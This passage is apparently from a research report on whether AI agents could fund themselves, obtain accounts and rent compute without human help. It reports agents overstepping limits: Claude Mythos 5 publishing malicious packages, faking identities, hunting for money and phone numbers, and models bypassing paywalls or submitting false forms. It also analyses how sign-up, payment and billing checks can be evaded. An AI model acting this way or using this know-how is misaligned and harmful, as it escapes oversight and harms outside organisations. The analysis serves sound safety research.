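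Testing agents on real services would close some of these gaps, but it could harm people who never agreed to take part. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the Institute gave several models in July 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done.

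The Institute's goals for future research include end-to-end tests against realistic defences, and it is developing a simulation of an AI company's internal systems, including security measures. The simulation would help measure how well an agent can escape its developer's control. It would show less about how a bank or cloud provider would then treat the agent. The best evidence on that comes from human fraud and from the few cases in which an agent has dealt with a real service, such as Claude Mythos 5's attempt to register an account.

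## Earning money: shops, fundraising and self-funding agents

Since 2025, companies and hobbyists have let agents serve real customers and pay bills. The results show how much of an agent's compute honest work would pay for. METR's best-known estimate from 2024 was about fraud. Fraud may well pay better, but banks and police have little reason to interfere with lawful work.

### The break-even condition

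An agent pays its own way if its monthly income is at least equal to its monthly costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that could fund themselves, write the condition roughly like this:

expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Losses on bad deals also belong on the right-hand side. The condition compares averages, so an agent that meets it can still go broke. If it owes $300 a month and has $300 saved, one month without income leaves it with nothing.

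In August 2026 a hobbyist in Poland gave an agent a server and a wallet holding 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. The agent's only job was to pay for itself. The hobbyist's funding appeal, Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, gives the balance a month later as 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned $1.11. The server cost about $10 a day, or $300 over thirty days, so the agent's income covered about 0.4% of the server bill, before counting any model fees. (The appeal gives the ratio of cost to income as 125, but thirty days at that price makes it about 270.) If the agent had paid for the server from its wallet, it would have run out of money on the third day.

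The agent's work seems to have been decent. It entered 50 bounties, which are tasks with a prize attached, and none of its entries were rejected. It won two, one against 128 people. But all its income came from bounties that people had posted, and nobody bought anything it offered for sale. The owner admits that results from one agent can't show whether the market or the agent is at fault.

### Project Vend

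A shop is easier in one respect, because the customers are already there. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, ordered the goods and dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system.

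It lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, attributes the steepest drop to metal cubes. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

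Claude was good at finding suppliers but bad at bargaining. That weakness would be expensive for an agent that depends on its earnings, since anyone it trades with can keep asking for a better price.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business grew to include machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claude to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

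Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

In one message, the chief executive reported $2,649.20 of revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and demanded a 50% margin. If the business had met the revenue target at that margin, it would have made a profit of $2,500 a month, a little more than the rent on one H100 at late-November prices. Neither report mentions what it cost to run Claude, so even in a profitable week the shop's profit may not have covered that cost.

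The newer models still overlooked laws, and staff could still fool them. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claude tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and an employee persuaded it that a colleague, Mihir, had won an election for chief executive. These models are old now, and their successors may be harder to trick. But Anthropic suspected that the models made these mistakes because they were trained to be helpful, which greater intelligence alone might not fix.

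Anthropic and Andon Labs provided the business's premises, its starting money and the companies in whose name it operated. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, in the first phase, played the part of the wholesaler. Claude couldn't pay for goods itself in the second phase, so a person checked every purchase. Project Vend is therefore decent evidence about whether an agent can trade at a profit, but not about whether one could open a shop on its own.

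### The AI Village

The agents in the AI Village had to find their own donors. AI Digest, which runs the village, gives each agent a computer and access to a group chat, sets them a goal, and streams the results. In April 2025 it asked four agents to raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they worked for 30 days, about two hours a day, and collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

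A forum post, *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, calculates that the agents raised $8.27 each per hour. That is nearly three times the hourly rent on an H100, though the post guesses that the agents used more in resources than they raised. The bigger problem with treating this as evidence that agents could fund themselves is that donors were giving to a charity, and most of them had been watching the agents.

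AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026, with much more capable models and about the same number of hours. The agents raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited audience, since people could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other agents. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

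The agents in the second fundraiser needed approval before contacting strangers, so an unsupervised agent might collect more. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* notes that approvals were slow and that the campaign relied heavily on a few helpful people. One supporter was an unpaid tester throughout the campaign and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do.

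Agents did no better at selling goods. In summer 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from online shops for T-shirts and stickers. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the final figures, which an organiser took from the shops' accounts. Claude Opus 4 won with $126 profit on $564 of sales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68, OpenAI's o3 made $39 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made $22. AI Digest lists 31 hours for the contest, so the agents averaged about $2 each per hour, less than the price of renting one H100. At least some customers were viewers of the project.

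Most of the agents' lost time went on using web pages. Gemini clicked in the wrong places and reported the results as bugs until a person worked out what it was doing. Most of the shirts were on sale in only one size. o3 mistakenly concluded that it had no orders when it had eight. Newer models use computers far better, so these failures are poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

Websites' defences against bots may last longer. Reddit suspended one agent during the first fundraiser, and its automatic moderator removed every post o3 tried to make about its shop. Two agents got past CAPTCHAs by asking viewers to solve them, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. The organisers supplied a human's identity for steps that required one. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents had the personal details of Adam, one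 of the organisers. A printing company made the goods.

### Agents meant to pay for their own servers

In February 2026 Conway Research released the Automaton, an open-source program that gives a model a cryptocurrency wallet and the goal of earning enough to keep running. Its creator, Sigil Wen, wrote in the project's description, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The Innermost Loop newsletter's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) relayed a long list of ways the agents would make money, from trading on prediction markets to cold-calling businesses.

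The spending is much better documented than the income. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said thousands of the agents were already running. They used up server credit within minutes each time Wen added $1,000, and Wen had reached the limit on several personal credit cards. Wen was vague about which strategies were making money, and the summary suggests that successful agents keep quiet for the same reason human traders do. Secrecy could explain why nobody described the strategies, but not why agents that covered their costs would need their creator's credit cards.

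Similar agents have lost money, according to published accounts. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* (vmxd) examines another project that promised an AI able to earn its own existence. Its agent completed 276 goals in 14 days but earned nothing. An agent called Sami covered about 2% of its costs, according to *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post on its own blog, samiopenlife. One writing platform banned Sami and another suspended its account, both without giving a reason, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids.

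Sami's case also shows how a success story can start. Enterprise DNA repeated a social media claim, with a warning to treat it carefully, that researchers had given six agents $600 each and that only Sami had kept itself going. If those figures are right, the $600 plus $50 of income would cover little more than a quarter of the $2,370 in costs, and somebody else paid the rest.

The largest revenue claim is for Felix, an agent that Nat Eliason set up in January. eBiz Facts' *New business ideas*, a newsletter about ways to make money, credits it with $177,417 of revenue in about two months. At that rate, its revenue would cover the rent for eight B300s, enough to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with about $25,000 a month left over, but this doesn't account for Felix's other costs. Felix's products included a guide to hiring an AI, a marketplace for agent tools and a consulting service,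 so it was selling to people interested in agents, a market that may not have room for many more sellers like it. Felix also had an owner to review its work, and acknowledged that it still needed Eliason.

### Paid remote work

Freelance work is a much bigger market, and the Remote Labor Index measures how well agents can do it. The test consists of 240 projects that human freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the original. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

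Whether that is enough to support an agent depends on how much the work pays and how much each attempt costs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the average project had paid $632.60. It capped spending per project at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Multiplying the average payment by the success rate gives a rough expected income per attempt.

| Model | Projects accepted | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
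|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

This is close to breaking even. The researchers set the spending limits high enough that most projects would finish below them. If Fable 5 spent an average of $100 per attempt, it would cover its costs. If it spent the full $150 every time, it would need a success rate of about 24%, which the next generation of models could plausibly reach.

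The calculation also assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Half of the projects had paid $200 or less. If Fable 5's successes were typical $200 jobs, its expected income would be only $32 per attempt. However, a real freelancer can choose which jobs to take. Early agents did best at audio work, logos and report writing, and an agent that took only such jobs would waste less on failures. It would need to judge its own work well, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about what they have produced. GPT-5.5, for example, passed off a generated picture as a view of its 3D model.

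The test covered only part of a freelancer's job. The researchers supplied the brief, the computer and the software, and excluded projects that required dealing directly with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks in three such tests are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A real agent would first have to win each job, and having five out of six deliveries rejected would soon ruin its ratings.

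Ratings may matter less than they used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who analysed 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. This shift helps an agent with no history get its first job, but the agent would have to compete on price with everyone who uses the same models legally. This fits the argument from the 2024 forum discussion that competition would leave a rogue agent little surplus to spend on growth.

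All three models in the table are also closed, so an agent that no company would serve would have to earn money with an open-weight model. At late-November prices, an agent running on a single H100 would need about eleven accepted $200 projects a month to pay the rent, and its model would be far smaller than the leading ones.

### How agents pay, and whose name is on the payment

Until recently, an agent with its own money would have had trouble spending it. Banks and card companies want a named customer, and card fees make small purchases impractical. Stripe's standard US fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would take almost all of a 31-cent payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites such fees as one reason agents that pay a few cents per request can't rely on cards.

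*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists four payment systems for agents, from Coinbase, Google, Visa, and a partnership of Stripe and Tempo Labs. Coinbase's system, x402, has by far the most traffic. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent uses its wallet's secret key to sign an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC. An intermediary company, known as a facilitator, submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a public record of transactions, and pays the processing fee. The seller then delivers what the agent requested.

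x402 removes the identity check at the moment of payment. Whoever holds a wallet's private key can pay, and the public transaction record doesn't show who that is. Google's and Visa's payment systems are built around a customer who has authorised the agent to shop, so they offer little to an agent without one.

The wallet still needs initial funding, which in the Polish experiment came from the owner. A person who buys USDC at a regulated exchange has to pass its identity check. An agent could avoid that check by earning USDC directly, if it found customers. Its payments could also be blocked. Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 transactions by May 2026, and each could refuse to serve a wallet. The company that issues USDC can also freeze coins at a particular address.

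Customers are scarce as well. Jin and colleagues counted $639,049 of x402 payments on Base, the system's main blockchain, over 30 days in summer 2026. There were 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers, so the average seller took in $7.58.

Even that is probably too generous. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, analyzed 137 million payments made over 280 days. They classified 21% of the payments as fictitious, such as a wallet paying itself, and another 64% as transfers within a group of linked wallets, though some of those wallets may belong to legitimate companies moving their own money. Of the $44 million total, they could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. About $20 million more went to recipients they couldn't identify, and may or may not be real trade.

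The traceable part averages about $20,000 a month over the period. If agents had earned all of it and spent it only on compute, they could have rented nine H100s, or about a thousand if every payment that might be real is counted. Most sellers earn almost nothing. Among recipients in x402's main catalogue that had ever been paid, the median had earned $3.96 in total. By the Polish hobbyist's own count, the median listing earned two cents a month. At that rate, the agent would have needed 15,000 listings to pay for its server, about as many as the whole registry contained.

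These systems have weakened the payment barrier for small purchases from sellers who accept them. Qu and colleagues point out that some model APIs and cloud services take cryptocurrency. However much money the agent has, though, it still needs a provider that will let it open an account, and a provider that accepts cryptocurrency can still ask who the customer is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a wallet also doesn't stop the people who administer the agent's server from shutting it down.

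## Opening an account: Claude Mythos 5 and the phone number

An accident at Anthropic showed how a strong model copes with sign-up forms when nobody has given it a phone number, a payment card or a name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public website and spent most of a long run trying to use one.

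In the exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret data on the network of a made-up company. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had left the connection open by mistake. Nobody meant to test account registration, so no researcher was there to help the model past an obstacle.

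### From a package to a phone number

Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the made-up company's machines to install. To do this, it needed an account on the main public registry for Python software, which required an email address, and getting an email address required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to get money to pay for one through online payment companies and cryptocurrency, which also failed. Finally, it found a free email provider that let it register without a phone number and that the registry had not blocked.

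Mythos 5 started without a phone number or a debit card, unlike ARC Evals' GPT-4 agent, so its run better shows what an agent can get for itself.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment with a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions, each a single command or other use of a tool. It gives a range of 10 to 34 hours of active work for the runs in all the incidents, but no separate figure for this run. The hours in this table are estimates, calculated as if the model worked at an even pace.

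| Stage | Actions | Share of the run | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying email providers | 85–300 | 11% | 1 to 4 hours |
| Looking for a phone number, and briefly for money | 300–560 | 14% | 1½ to 5 hours |
| From there to the start of publication | 560–1,395 | 44% | 4½ to 15 hours |

The last stage includes finding the lenient email provider and registering, but Anthropic does not break it down further. The model took about 1,300 actions and between 7 and 24 hours to get from the first email provider to publication, while a person with a phone could have opened the same account in minutes.

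The registry's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour. In that time, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database, something it could not have done by signing up for an account.

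Mythos 5 continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Anthropic found the incident only in late July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's agents had carried out an intrusion.

The registry removed the package in less than an hour. A cloud provider that closed a suspicious account as quickly might cut an agent off before its model was in place, because copying the weights of a trillion-parameter model can take more than an hour. But the registry had an easier job because it could inspect the package for malicious code, whereas a language model running on a rented GPU looks like most other customers' workloads.

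### The obstacles that held

Mythos 5 never got a phone number or any money. Cloud providers commonly ask new customers for a payment card, and some ask for a phone number, so the requirements it failed to meet are more like those for renting a machine than the one it met. These failures are the best evidence in this case that sign-up barriers still worked against a leading model in 2026.

This is still only modest evidence, partly because the model stopped looking for a phone number once it had an email address and no longer needed the number. An agent with no free alternative might have continued for thousands of actions, or asked a person for help.

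The model's belief that it was in a simulation may also have made it worse at finding money. According to Anthropic, it wondered whether a cryptocurrency payment page would have a button for simulating a payment, as mock websites often do. At a card checkout, it entered a card number that exists only for testing. These approaches might have worked on a mock website, but not on a real one. An agent that knew it was dealing with real companies would presumably have tried other approaches.

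The model's safety training may also have held it back. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, but the training was still in place. In a replay of the run, researchers interrupted the model just before it searched for an email address and asked why it was continuing if the target might be real. It replied that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful step, and that it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

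That promise deserves little weight. The run Anthropic disclosed included no check of identity documents, so the promise was never tested, and other replays suggest that the model's restraint faded quickly. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the permitted systems, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The model made its promise at action 81 and might not have kept it at action 400.

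Anthropic also found the model treating payment details carelessly during training. On one simulated website, it had no card, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. In other training tasks, it guessed card numbers or filled in application forms with invented personal and financial information. The model was right that these websites were fake. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

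### Why one lenient provider was enough

As far as Anthropic reports, the email providers that required a phone number kept Mythos 5 out. This did not protect the registry, because it also accepted addresses from a provider that did not require one. The registry was in effect relying on email companies to check its customers, so its protection was only as strong as the checks of the most lenient provider it accepted.

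To avoid giving a phone number, an agent needs only one email provider that doesn't ask for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a registry accepts addresses from 50 email providers, and each independently has a 95% chance of requiring a phone number. The chance that all 50 require one is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even if the chance for each provider is 99%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one doesn't require a number.

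The strict providers caused a delay, but it cost little. At late-November prices, an agent would pay about $70 to rent a single H100 for 24 hours while it searched. It would need to search only once, because it could record the lenient provider's name for its copies.

The registry could ask for a phone number itself, which would make the choice of email provider irrelevant. But phone numbers also come from companies, and an agent could look for one that sells them with few checks. Each added requirement helps only if the companies that supply what it asks for are consistently strict, or if there are few of them. Blocking known throwaway email addresses, as the registry did, has a similar weakness, because the list has to include every provider of such addresses.

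The same reasoning applies to cloud providers, except that an email address costs almost nothing to give away, while a provider that lets a customer use eight H200s without paying loses about $55 an hour. Even a provider that doesn't care who its customers are therefore has a strong reason to make sure they can pay. If it takes payment in advance, however, it has little commercial reason to check identity. An agent with money should therefore find a lenient seller of compute much more easily than an agent without money, such as Mythos 5.

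### How often models would try

The disclosed run is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched are not a suitable denominator, because few of their tasks would have given a model any reason to open an account.

To study the behaviour, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the seven other models ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 39% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had rates of 31% and 33%.

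Anthropic counted faking an identity as severely harmful, along with deceiving a person, planting malicious code and breaking into an outsider's system. It did not publish a separate rate for false identities, so the 82% is not the share of runs in which Mythos 5 would open an account under a false name. It also doesn't show whether a real website would accept one. An AI auditor that was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour invented the websites and determined how hard it was to sign up.

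The models were also right that the situation was fake. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did serious harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but assumed the people or accounts on them were bots or actors.

Replays of the original run only partly support the idea that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known the registry was real. Researchers added signs that it was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then said the registry might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload instead.

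Mythos 5 tried to open an account to finish a hacking exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond that, so none of this shows a model seeking compute. It matters for autonomous replication because an ordinary task led a model to look for an identity and money without anyone suggesting it. A model that needed a server to finish its task might do the same.

Anthropic found that the filters on its general-release models would have blocked the run almost at once, because the instructions described an attack. When researchers scored the model's actions alone, the filters still flagged more than 40% of the turns. But the filters are designed to detect hacking, so an agent that only wanted an email address and a cheap server would trigger them less. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, outside tests, partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it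 without these filters.

### False identities, shared accounts and fees

Mythos 5 had less trouble with accounts in the hacking challenge that the AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. In the most serious case, it created several false identities on a code-sharing site and used them to pressure the person in charge of a project to accept malicious code. The sign-up process didn't block the false identities, but the person was suspicious and refused the code.

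The challenge also showed that agents can reuse each other's accounts. One agent left public messages explaining how to use accounts it had set up, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. A sign-up check that takes a day to get past is a much weaker barrier if many agents can then use the same account, at least until the site closes it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). Unlike the 82%, this rate comes from the real internet, but it covers every kind of unsanctioned action. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

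Less capable models have also ignored limits on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and others in which it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

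One of the forms was a police department's page for tips about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have seen someone matching a description and left the name and contact fields blank. This is weak evidence about identity checks, since tip lines often accept anonymous reports on purpose.

The cases involving fees bear more directly on compute, because they suggest that an agent without money may try to avoid paying. This is easier with data than with a machine. A file behind a paywall already exists, and one mistake in the website's design can expose it at no cost to the owner. A GPU costs its owner money for every hour it runs, so an agent that uses one without paying leaves an unpaid bill that can be discovered.

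## Fraudulent cloud sign-ups and identity rules

For years, people have been getting cloud computing without paying for it, and their results show how well providers screen new customers. One group of cryptocurrency miners opened more than 130,000 accounts and got very little out of each, while Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, took $3.5 million worth of computing through a handful. Both signed up as new customers, as an agent without an account would have to do, and neither needed to break into a real customer's account.

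### What a provider checks

In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the cloud industry what providers require of new customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the replies. Providers had no common standard for what data they collected, but they normally required an email address and a way to pay.

An email address is a weak check, since Claude Mythos 5 needed only one lenient email company to get one. A payment card is a stronger check because it lets the provider charge for usage, and a bank has usually checked the cardholder. Some providers also ask for a phone number, which mainly makes it slower and more expensive to open accounts in bulk. Fraud-scoring software then compares the new account with past fraudulent ones, and the provider can refuse a customer with a bad score or pass the case to its staff.

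Once the account is open, the GPU quota applies, and staff may review any request to raise it. A billing limit caps what the customer can owe before paying.

The billing limit does the most to contain a fraud, because it works even if the provider is wrong about who the customer is. A customer who rents eight H200s and pays at the end of the month could owe $40,200 before missing a payment. A $200 limit would stop the machine in under four hours.

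### 130,000 accounts on free and trial offers

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the miners Automated Libra and their campaign PurpleUrchin. The group was based in South Africa and mostly used free trials of cloud services.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), written for the security company Sysdig, was the first public description of PurpleUrchin. Sysdig had found about 2,900 accounts on three platforms. Less than three months later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported more than 130,000, including 100,723 on a single platform. Some of the additional accounts may have been created between the two reports, but Unit 42 also had much better evidence, including 250 GB of data from the group's own operation.

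Software did nearly everything, from filling in the sign-up form to running the mining programs and trading the coins. At the peak, in November 2022, it opened three to five accounts a minute on one site. At four a minute, opening 130,000 accounts would take about 23 days, though Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019. Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 mentions a language model. Ordinary scripts were enough, so an agent that can write and run scripts should be able to handle this kind of sign-up too.

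Unit 42 did not report how many attempts failed, so the figures don't give a success rate. A low rate would hardly have mattered to a program that could keep trying at almost no cost. RepliBench's pass@10, which measures success in at least one of ten attempts, is therefore a fair guide for sign-ups of this kind.

The group got only small machines. Morin describes free accounts with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On one site, these accounts could run for 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours, and Morin estimates that each cost the provider $15 a month. To earn $137, the group would have needed about $103,000 of the provider's resources, which at $15 per account is nearly 6,900 accounts earning about two cents each.

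At two cents an account, even a tiny extra cost for each sign-up would have made the mining unprofitable. Morin reports that many providers had already made their trials slower to open or started to require a valid card. The miners carried on anyway, and Morin suggests they may have been practising before moving on to more valuable coins.

Providers have good reason to keep free machines small. Many people who try a service never pay for it, so each trial has to cost the provider little. Renting out an H100 for 33 hours would bring in about $98 at late-November prices, and in a shortage other customers are waiting to rent it.

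Small machines are good enough for mining, but not for a large language model. Kimi K2.6's files total 594 GB, which would fill 75 machines with 8 GB of memory each and leave no room to run the model. The machines would also have to exchange results over ordinary network connections for every token, and the model would stop whenever one account ran out of free time.

A single free machine could hold a model with 9 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up 4.5 GB. The model would run slowly without a GPU, and the agent would need 22 accounts, one after another, to keep it running for a month. An agent that uses a model through an API could run on a free machine, but it would still have to pay for the API.

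Unit 42 found that Automated Libra used free resources and also ran up bills it never paid, on accounts with fake or possibly stolen card details. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, enough to rent one H100 for 64 hours. It suspects that the group owed much more on other accounts and services.

### The Parks case

Parks's accounts were far more valuable. *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024) announced charges against him of wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. From January to August 2021, Parks registered accounts with two well-known cloud providers under various names and company affiliations. The providers gave him higher levels of service and let him defer payment. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers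 of $3.5 Million* reports that, according to the indictment, this service included GPUs.

Parks allegedly defrauded two cloud providers, one of $2.5 million and the other of more than $969,000, according to DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*. He had five accounts at one of them, according to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. Whichever provider that was, it lost an average of at least $190,000 per account, about a thousand times the $190 debt that Unit 42 found.

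Parks used the machines to mine just over $970,000 of cryptocurrency, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. Automated Libra earned about a tenth of a cent per dollar, by Morin's estimate. An agent that wanted the compute for itself would not need to turn it into money, so a fraud that earns a miner little per dollar of computing could still be worthwhile for the agent.

Over eight months, $3.5 million is about $437,500 a month, enough to rent eleven machines with eight H200s each at late-November 2026 prices. If each machine could serve 250 lightly used agents, they would support about 2,750, which is in the lower part of the range METR considered in 2024. Parks used 2021 hardware, so the comparison is only about money, but it shows that one person could obtain computing on that scale without paying.

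Reddick reports that the providers suspended accounts for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", but that Parks twice started using a new account within a day. If a fraudster needs one day to replace an account and each account lasts a month, the fraudster has a working account about 97% of the time.

Parks also had advantages that an agent lacks. He ran real companies, had bank accounts and could deal with the providers' staff in person. An agent could probably write to the staff just as persuasively, but it would have no registered company for them to look up. The case shows that a person can get past a GPU quota and the people who administer it, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could.

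Prosecution came too late to protect the providers. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. That December he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the office's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the court left restitution to be set later.

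Parks was also unusually easy to catch, because he moved some of the proceeds through traditional bank accounts and boasted about the scheme in a YouTube video. More careful fraudsters are less likely to end up in court, so the public record probably understates how often such frauds succeed.

The table compares how the providers' checks fared in the two cases. It leaves out phone numbers, because neither case provides evidence about them.

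| Layer | Automated Libra | Parks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up form and email | Failed more than 130,000 times | Failed |
| Payment details | Failed on some accounts | Failed |
| Fraud detection | Unknown number of accounts blocked | Closed accounts, but he returned |
| GPU quota and staff review | Hardly tested, since the miners used ordinary processors | Failed |
| Billing limit | Known debts stayed small | Failed, because the providers let him pay later |

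The quota and the billing limit did not stop Parks because the providers agreed to relax them. A provider that always refused would lose honest customers, since a growing company may well need more GPUs at short notice and time to pay for them. But the shortage of 2026 has probably made providers less generous, because a company that can sell every GPU it owns has little reason to offer credit to a customer it doesn't know.

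Ether, one of the coins Parks mined, switched in September 2022 to a system that doesn't use mining, which removed one of the main reasons for stealing GPU time. An agent that wants GPUs to run a model would still have that reason to steal it.

### The 2024 proposal to verify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump had ordered such a rule in January 2021, and President Biden extended the plan to AI in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. Parks, though a domestic customer, exploited the same weakness by returning quickly after each suspension.

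Under the proposal, providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, IP address and source of payment. They would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, including anyone abroad who owned at least 25% of a customer company. The proposal also covered free trials. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models that could be used for hacking.

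Each provider could choose its own verification method, as long as the method gave it a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The Bureau decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome. It also asked for comments on whether a customer should be able to use an account before the check was complete. Early access could matter more to an agent than the strictness of the check, because an account with eight H200s that works for three days while staff examine a document provides about $4,000 worth of computing.

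The rule would have covered Automated Libra's use of American platforms because the group was foreign, but it would not have required providers to verify the identity of Parks, who lived in Nebraska. Providers would have had to collect American customers' details but not check them, so the rule's effect depended largely on whether providers could tell Americans from foreigners. The Bureau asked whether the information it proposed to collect would be enough to do this. An agent has no nationality, and it could have avoided the check by falsely claiming to be American.

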